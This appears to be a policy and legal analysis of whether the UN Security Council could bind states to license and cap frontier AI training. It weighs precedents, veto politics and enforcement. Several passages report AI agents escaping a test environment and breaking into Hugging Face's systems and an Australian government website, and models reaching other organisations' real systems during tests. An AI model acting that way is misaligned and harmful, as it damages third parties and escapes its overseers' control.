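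Loss of control is a newer kind of claim. At the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into his company's systems. On the same day, the Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files through a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. These incidents show that AI agents can escape a test and break into other people's systems, even a foreign government's. But they did not cause deaths or upheaval on the scale that led to most of the Council's earlier findings.

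The larger danger is a forecast. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat" and that the dangers were "real and imminent". In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers who had presented at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. A forecast can be enough for the Council, which found the Ebola outbreak a threat partly because of the unrest it might cause. But a state that opposed the rule would repeat Pakistan's argument of 2004 that a danger must be imminent to be a threat to the peace.

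The two grounds also support different rules. A finding about weapons would justify requiring developers to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and to guard the weights. It would not easily justify limiting every large training run, because a smaller model trained on the wrong data might help a terrorist more than a larger one trained on harmless data. Loss of control fits a general compute limit better, since the concern is general ability, which has tended to grow with the scale of training. The weapons ground therefore has more support in Council practice but supports a narrower rule. The illustration cites both grounds, which would help its legal defence but might lose it votes.

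Little has been published on the trigger. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* calls the meaning of AI for threat determinations "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify it. Most of its examples, such as automated targeting, disinformation and cyber operations, involve AI worsening an existing conflict. Determining that a training run in a commercial data centre is a threat, with no conflict nearby, would be a larger step. Speakers at the Council's September 2025 debate warned that the misuse of AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Such speeches help to show what members believe, but only a resolution can make the determination.

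### Testing the paragraphs

Paragraph 1 would clearly bind states because it uses "decides" and "shall", and the text cites Chapter VII and contains an express finding. Naming Article 41 also makes it hard to read the resolution as permission for air strikes on data centres.

The resolution's scope would depend on how it describes the parties it binds. If the drafters copied the term "non-state actor" from resolution 1540, a company training a model under a defence contract could argue that it was exempt because it was acting with a state's lawful authority. The phrase "any person or company" would cover that company, but not a government that trains a model in its own laboratory.

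Paragraph 1 is also much weaker than the draft agreements. It would license what they would ban, and each state would license its own companies. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Council for licensing in September 2026. But if the Council left the conditions to each government, as it left the definition of terrorism in resolution 1373, developers could move to the country with the loosest conditions. The annex would set minimum standards to prevent this. Writing them would be most of the work, and the Council's fifteen members have little expertise of their own to do it.

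A fixed threshold would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the resolution's three years could match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Paragraph 3 therefore lets the committee amend the annex. The sanctions on North Korea provide a precedent, since a committee can add items to the list of banned goods. But this power moves the rule further from any parliament, because diplomats could agree in a closed meeting to lower the threshold that companies are subject to. The committee would decide by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could block a change.

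The scope of paragraph 2 depends on the chip threshold in the annex. A threshold of 16 H100s would match the 2025 draft, but it would oblige every government to look for equipment that fits in a few cabinets. According to the draft, registering clusters of 100 chips would take about 100 days, and registering clusters of 16 would take two years. The Council could start at 10,000 chips, since intelligence services can probably find clusters of that size without help, and lower the threshold later. This would burden few countries and still cover the sites where developers train the largest models. An annex with numbers would also answer South Africa's complaint in 2004 that a rule without a list leaves each state to guess what it covers.

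Reporting is the weakest part. The illustration uses "shall report", which is firmer than the "calls upon" the Council used in resolutions 1373 and 1540. But many states reported late under those resolutions, and a committee that only reads government reports cannot find a hidden computing cluster. Both draft agreements provide for inspections, and the 2025 draft also relies on satellites, whistleblowers and the intelligence services of the United States and China. The Council could in theory order all states to admit inspectors, since the list of measures in Article 41 is not exhaustive, but its closest precedent is Iraq in 1991, a single country that had just lost a war.

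A new committee might not be possible either. The NYU Center on International Cooperation says a new Council body for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than there is, and recommends adapting existing bodies. The obvious candidate is the 1540 committee, which already reviews national laws and export controls but would need technical staff for AI.

Paragraph 4 helps with the legal objections by treating the rule as an emergency measure, which fits Talmon's view of Council legislation. His other conditions would require an open debate before the vote and a real link between the threshold and peace.

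An end date also reverses the effect of the veto, because a single permanent member could then end the rule by blocking its renewal. A three-year limit is also far shorter than the term of the 2025 draft, which has unlimited duration and under which a halt could last decades. As a compromise, the Council could borrow from the snapback in resolution 2231 and let the rule continue unless a majority voted to end it. Governments would be reluctant to accept that for a rule on their own industries.

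### Private developers or governments' own programmes

Like resolution 1540, the illustration requires states to control private actors. A resolution could also limit what states themselves do, with a paragraph such as "Decides that no State shall train an AI model above the threshold". The two treaty drafts include both kinds of obligation.

The first model suits AI better than it suited weapons in one way. Governments build nuclear weapons, but companies build most leading AI models. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. He adds that bodies like the United Nations are poorly suited to dealing directly with companies. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem because it binds states and leaves them to bind the companies.

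Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the Council should widen resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction. She sees a gap in the present text, which seems to leave out technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. The gap is smaller than she suggests, because paragraph 3 requires controls on "related materials", which a footnote defines to include technology on national control lists that "could be used" to design or produce these weapons. A state that put certain AI models on its control list would arguably bring them under the resolution without a new Council vote. Paragraph 2 already requires laws against making such weapons, whatever tools the maker uses.

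Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the Council pursue narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Resolution 1540 already requires most of such a ban for private groups, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method. A new resolution could still add duties on developers that neither instrument mentions, such as testing their models before release.

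The comparison with resolution 1540 fails because that resolution required states to forbid conduct that almost all of them condemned, such as selling nerve gas to terrorists. Training a large model is an ordinary commercial activity, and a licensing rule would restrict legitimate firms because of what their products might do. Resolution 2396, which required states to collect data from airlines, is a partial precedent for imposing duties on lawful companies, but it did not limit what those companies could build.

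A cap on governments' own AI development has less precedent. The Council has limited states' own programmes only one country at a time. Its order that Iran stop enriching uranium is the closest precedent, because enrichment, like AI, has civilian uses. But that order rested on Iran's own record with inspectors, and no such record could justify a similar order to all 193 UN members.

Article 26 would be a further obstacle, since Talmon reads it as preventing the Council from banning a type of weapon for every state. Frontier AI, like a computer, is not an armament in the ordinary sense. But a provision aimed at defence ministries' models would invite an Article 26 objection, and the permanent members would have the strongest reasons to raise it.

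The model based on resolution 1540 therefore has a much closer precedent, but it leaves a large gap because a government could take over a company's largest project and continue it as a state programme. A rule on private developers alone might even encourage states to move the most dangerous work into secret facilities. The Council could reduce this risk by using "calls upon" to ask states to apply the same standards to their own laboratories, but that wording would probably not bind them.

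### What would still need a statute

The resolution would bind the United States under international law on the day of the vote, but it would not directly bind American companies. American courts would almost certainly treat paragraph 1 as not self-executing, because it tells states to adopt laws. The president would then need authority from Congress to apply it to companies.

Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act would give the president some of the authority needed to carry out the resolution, and the illustration cites Article 41 partly to trigger that section. The president could probably use it to stop chip exports or to bar a foreign developer from renting an American data centre. But because the section concerns foreign dealings, it would not clearly cover the most important case, an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. Since 2022 the Supreme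 Court has also required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance, which would surely include a licensing system for the AI industry.

Reporting would be easier. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents gather information from industry, to require companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term. Another president could probably restore the requirement as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

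Everything else in the resolution would need a statute:

- a licensing authority, and penalties for unlicensed training;
- inspection of private data centres, with warrants where the owner refuses;
- compensation if the government takes or moves privately owned chips, which the Fifth Amendment requires when it takes property for public use;
- limits on publishing weights.

Limits on publishing would be the hardest to defend in court. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, but whether this protection extends to model weights is uncertain. Scher and colleagues point to the rule that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, but they acknowledge that no court has settled whether the rule is constitutional.

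Their other precedents show that the Council route would save little. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress still had to pass an implementing act in 1998 to bind American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol. A resolution would spare the president the two-thirds vote in the Senate, but the implementing law would still need majorities in both houses. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told the Council that Americans' own representatives will make such rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

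The American president directs the defence and energy departments, and could order their programmes to stay below a threshold without a new law, unless Congress had required the work. Of the two models, a rule on the government's own programmes has the weaker international precedent but would be easier for an American president to carry out.

British ministers could do more by themselves, using section 8 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 to ban unlicensed training, with criminal penalties. The ban would stand unless either House of Parliament annulled it. Sanctions regulations already use licences, so the form would be familiar. A court would probably protect a company's wish to train a model less than the Supreme Court protected the Ahmed brothers' access to their own money.

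An Act of Parliament would be a sounder basis for a permanent regulator with its own inspectors, fees and access to training code. Ministers would also lose their main legal ground for the ban when the resolution lapsed. In Britain, a Council decision could lead to a working ban within weeks without Parliament voting for it, while the United States would have to wait for Congress to implement the same text.

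### The case for the General Assembly or a treaty

Many people who want international rules on AI would not start with the Security Council. Its members hold "diverging views" on its role in addressing AI threats, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording of a Council statement on AI to disagreement over whether the Council should help govern AI at all. Security Council Report's 2026 research report favours more regular Council work on AI, but only on questions of peace and security and as a complement to other intergovernmental processes. That would leave room for a finding on AI and weapons, but much less for a licensing system.

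On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight. For this he pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and to the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel but cannot turn the results of the dialogue or the panel into binding rules. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, was only a recommendation.

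Others want a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, with their inspectorates, as the strongest precedents for AI. A treaty gives negotiators time to write technical rules, and a state that has agreed to inspections is more likely to cooperate with them. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The 2025 draft regards even one country outside the rules as a danger to all the others, and that concern favours a Council decision because it binds every UN member at once.

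Chesterman doubts that governments would accept either. He sees no political appetite for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. He also thinks the nuclear comparison is weak, because nuclear technology depends on specific materials while AI is a vague term for many things. That is a good objection to regulating AI in general, but it is weaker against a rule on the largest training runs, which depend on scarce and traceable chips, at least until better methods make smaller clusters sufficient.

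The NYU Center on International Cooperation suggests a slower route, in which debates in the Council and the Assembly build customary law. This could establish a principle such as human control over the use of force, but not a number like 10²⁴ or a register of data centres, because custom grows out of what states already do.

A resolution could bind states until a treaty replaces it. A drafter could add to paragraph 4 that each state's duties also end when an AI treaty with equivalent limits enters into force for that state. Without this clause, the resolution would take priority over the treaty under Article 103.

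## Whether a resolution on AI could pass and be enforced

A resolution on frontier AI would need nine votes in the Council and no veto. The Council has discussed AI many times since 2023, but as far as public reports show, no member had introduced a binding draft on the subject by early December 2026.

### What the Council has produced

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to The Indian Express, the American delegate spoke against governments using AI for censorship or repression, while China's compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse". Security Council Report lists the meetings held over the next two years, including informal ones that members hosted outside the Council's official programme.

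| Date | Meeting or text | Host or author | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI | United Kingdom | Meeting record |
| December 2023 | Informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation | Albania, United Arab Emirates | No Council document |
| December 2024 | Ministerial briefing | United States | Meeting record |
| April 2025 | Informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI | Greece, France, South Korea | No Council document |
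| September 2025 | High-level debate | South Korea | Meeting record |
| December 2025 | Joint statement | Slovenia, France, Denmark, Greece | Statement by four members |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing on frontier AI risks | France | Meeting record |
| 29 October 2026 | Debate on technology and security at sea | Greece | Meeting record |
| 24 November 2026 | Debate on technology and conflict resolution | Latvia | Meeting record |

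A meeting record is only an account of what each delegation said. A presidential statement carries more weight because all fifteen members must agree on its wording, but it normally creates no duties. The Council issued one in October 2024 on scientific developments in general.

The joint statement of 31 December 2025 had less standing than that because only four members supported it. They promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate but, as the Stimson Center notes, took no position on how to govern AI.

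Council members find it hard to agree even on non-binding statements. In September 2026 they negotiated their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over references to specific groups and new language on technology.

Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, said when she took over the presidency in November that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, a task she left to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. She was describing what members wanted, and the Charter would not stop them from changing their minds. Latvia, Greece and eight other members have set up an informal expert group on technology and security, according to *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة*, from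 the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. Those ten members could pass a resolution if nobody vetoed it, but joining the group is weak evidence of how a government would vote.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France called this meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking that can be used for harm. That is close to the reasoning behind resolution 1540.

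The meeting followed several AI incidents over the summer. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's escaped agents over five days. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

Three of the speakers made detailed requests, which Xinhua set out:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.
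- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as his proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, with common testing standards and a system for notifying others of serious incidents.
- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, shared reporting, and agreements to promote methods that make AI safe by design, in addition to licensing.

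All three wanted governments to report incidents to one another. Only Bengio's licensing proposal would clearly require a developer to get permission. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it aligned, monitored and safe, but he was addressing companies, not governments.

Bengio also disputed the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. If he is right, the companies could slow down without waiting for governments. A binding rule would still matter, because a company that slows down voluntarily cannot be sure its rivals will do the same.

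In response to the attack on his company, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, and for more open-source AI so that a few companies and countries do not hold all the capability. A resolution restricting the release of model weights would work against the second aim.

### Where the permanent members stand

The United States opposed global rules outright. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," Michael Kratsios told the Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international work on sharing best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

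China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that Fu accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". These statements do not commit China to a binding Council decision. As long as an American veto is almost certain, China can speak in favour of international rules without having to accept any.

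France wanted the most. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN framework and to create a global mechanism for governing AI. He said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to what companies are doing, and stronger defences against incidents. He hoped for "a single set of global principles and standards" but did not ask for a resolution. He linked that work to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

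Russia objected to the Council itself. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He also said that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He wanted specialised bodies to deal with AI by consensus, and pointed to a group of government experts in Geneva that had agreed a report on autonomous weapons that month. He said states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control.

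Russia has acknowledged the danger. A year earlier, its diplomat Dmitry Polyansky had warned the Council that an AI race could create existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. At the debate of 24 November 2026, Ambassador Vasily Nebenzya maintained that the Charter and existing international law remain the foundations of security whatever the technology, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*.

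That month Russia also won a vote on AI in a committee of the General Assembly, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. Its text leaves out military uses, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries, and opposes monopoly by a few states and companies. Russia can win a majority in the Assembly for its own approach to AI, so it has less reason to help the Council take up the subject.

A sponsor would have to deal with both objections at once. Weaker obligations might reduce American opposition, but they would not satisfy Russia, which wants other bodies to handle the matter.

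#### The talks between the United States and China

The day after the Council meeting, Trump received Xi at the White House. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The talks led to a narrow arrangement on AI incidents, including a contact channel between the two governments.

They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks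 included that promise.

### Do general duties pass only when they are cheap?

American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, so a limit on large training runs would restrict those two countries the most, and each can veto it. France and Britain have smaller AI industries to protect. Any of the five permanent members could abstain and let a resolution pass, but the United States is very unlikely to do so, because it has told the Council that it "totally rejects" rules of this kind.

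Judging by the Council's earlier general rules, such duties seem to pass when they require little of the permanent members. Resolutions 1373, 1540, 2178 and 2396 all passed unanimously. They were aimed at terrorists or private smugglers, and the permanent members already had many of the required laws. The United States, for example, had been collecting airlines' passenger data for years before resolution 2396 required every state to do so. By contrast, Russia vetoed the 2024 draft resolution on nuclear weapons in space, a kind of weapon that American officials said Russia was developing.

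But a light burden on states does not guarantee that a resolution will pass. In 2021 Russia vetoed the draft on climate change and security, which would have imposed no emission limits on anyone. Russia objected partly because it thought the subject belonged elsewhere, as it now does with AI. Shared hostility to terrorists explains the four successes as well as a light burden does, because a government that vetoed them would have seemed to be protecting terrorists.

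As a rough guide, a duty that imposes little burden can pass if the permanent members also agree that the Council is the right place for it. Four resolutions and a few vetoes are too few to settle the matter. The voting record also leaves out drafts that sponsors never put forward because they expected a veto, and these probably include the most burdensome rules.

In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). These two countries could not stop the Assembly from making a recommendation, but either could have vetoed a binding resolution in the Council.

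This suggests that a duty to criminalise private use of AI for biological weapons has the best prospects. It would require little of the permanent members and let each legislature write its own law, as Kratsios said countries should. Russia co-sponsored resolution 1540, so it has accepted a Council rule of this type before. Today, the United States would probably veto a compute threshold low enough to bind the leading companies.

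A disaster could change those positions quickly. The September 11 attacks led to resolution 1373 in less than three weeks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and their escape did not move the American government towards global rules. A state whose own industry caused the harm might prefer to deal with it at home.

### How anyone would know about a breach

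Even if the Council adopted a licensing rule with a compute threshold, states and companies could break it in several ways, some far easier to notice than others.

| Breach | Who might find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A state passes no law | A Council committee, from national reports | A law on paper may go unenforced |
| A declared site exceeds the threshold | National inspectors, whistleblowers | The same chips train models and serve users |
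| A hidden site trains a large model | Intelligence services, researchers with satellite images | A small site looks like an ordinary data centre |
| A developer publishes the weights without a licence | Anyone online | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A government trains a model in secret | Foreign intelligence services | They may be unable to publish their evidence |

The second breach would be especially hard to prevent because the largest clusters could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. An annual report could only record it afterward. Inspectors would need continuous data from the site, and the state would have to agree to provide it.

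The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on companies and victims coming forward. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from its own systems, and Australia's prime minister disclosed the June intrusion into a government website only in September. A common duty to report incidents would help with the delays in both cases, but it would not expose a developer determined to hide a training run.

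Intelligence services might find a violation, but other governments would have reason to doubt them. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons to the Council, and much of it proved wrong.

#### What a committee could do

A Council committee can ask for reports, compare national laws, question governments and recommend action. It can also put companies on a sanctions list if the resolution allows it, but it cannot force its way into a data centre or fine a developer. Because these committees normally decide by consensus, a permanent member suspected of a breach could block any finding against itself.

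The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* adds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, and that its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm. A panel of outside experts could partly fill that gap. However, the Council would have to renew the panel's mandate, and vetoes have recently ended or blocked the panels on North Korea and Iran.

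Other groups can continue some of the monitoring. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created their own team to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. At a 2026 Council meeting, James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a research organisation, presented satellite images that appeared to show ships still loading banned North Korean cargo, according to Newsbomb's *OHE*. Similar groups could look for large undeclared data centres, though satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

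### Sanctions against a permanent member

Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes under Chapter VI and votes on the peaceful settlement of local disputes through regional bodies. A permanent member accused of breaking an AI resolution could therefore veto Chapter VII sanctions against itself. It could also veto its own suspension or expulsion from the United Nations, because the General Assembly can order either only on the Council's recommendation.

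The United States did something similar in 1986. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. In October, eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment, but the United States vetoed it. The United States was still legally bound to comply, but the Council could not enforce the judgment.

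A veto now has a small political downside for the state that casts it. Under a 2022 resolution, the General Assembly meets within ten working days of each veto to debate it, and that state usually has to explain itself in public. The Assembly can then recommend that members impose sanctions of their own, but it cannot require them to.

Export controls offer stronger pressure. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China without a Council decision, and a group of supplier governments could refuse chips to a country that broke the rule. But this works best against countries that depend on imported chips, which would not include the United States.

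Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is a special difficulty because it is not a member of the United Nations, where its government held China's seat until 1971, and so has no clear duty under Article 25. China regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would resist any text that treated it as a state. But Taiwan cut off trade with North Korea in 2017 in line with the Council's sanctions, so it might well apply an AI rule voluntarily.

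### A bilateral deal that the Council extends

One way around the veto is for the United States and China to first agree on limits for their own companies and laboratories and on how to check each other's compliance. They would then jointly propose a Security Council resolution requiring all other states to apply the same limits. The two governments with the most to lose would already have consented, and a developer could not escape the limits by moving to a third country.

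If the United States and China agreed on a resolution, they would still need seven more votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom. Russia would be the hardest to persuade, because it has asked for an inclusive process and its two rivals in AI would have settled the terms without it.

The Council has given force to agreements between a few powers before. It bound Syria to a timetable based on a plan negotiated by Russia and the United States, and it built resolution 2231 around the Iran deal. In both cases, the country that had to disarm or limit its programme had accepted the terms. If the Council extended an AI deal between a few powers to all UN members, it would bind more than 180 states that had agreed only to the Charter.

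A resolution that bound all states, including its two sponsors, would also be harder to leave than their bilateral deal. Either sponsor could withdraw from the deal but would remain bound by the resolution until the Council ended it, and the other sponsor could veto that. The sponsors might therefore make the resolution expire with their deal, or exempt themselves from it. An expiry clause would be easy to defend, but an exemption would turn a common safety rule into a restriction that the two sponsors placed on everyone else.

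The United States and China have so far agreed on little that the Council could extend to other states. They have an arrangement on incidents and some general language about human control, but no limit on training or release. The Council could still build on the incident arrangement by calling on all states to report serious incidents, as all three of the September speakers requested.

States can bargain over a treaty before deciding whether to join it, as they did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. States would have much less chance to bargain over a Council resolution, and 178 UN members would have no vote.

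This objection is especially strong for AI because few countries could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP today without foreign chips or investment. For most, the rule would have little effect at first but would limit what they could build later. Governments that already complain of monopoly would see a limit written by the two leading countries, which would keep the knowledge and models they had already built.

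Supporters can reply that a system escaping human control would put every state at risk, including those that will never build one, and that a country not covered by the rule could undo everyone else's restraint. These are good reasons for a universal rule, but not for letting two governments choose the number.

The sponsors could answer part of the complaint by going to the General Assembly first. Under Article 11 of the Charter, the Assembly may call the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger peace. An Assembly resolution asking the Council to act, with the proposed limits attached, would let all 193 members vote on the principle. The sponsors could then offer access to AI for medicine and science, an expiry date, and a promise to replace the resolution with a treaty.

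Such a vote would not be binding, and the sponsors might lose it. But a heavy defeat would be a useful warning, because enforcing the limits would depend on national officials who register chips and inspect data centres, often in countries that had voted against the rule.
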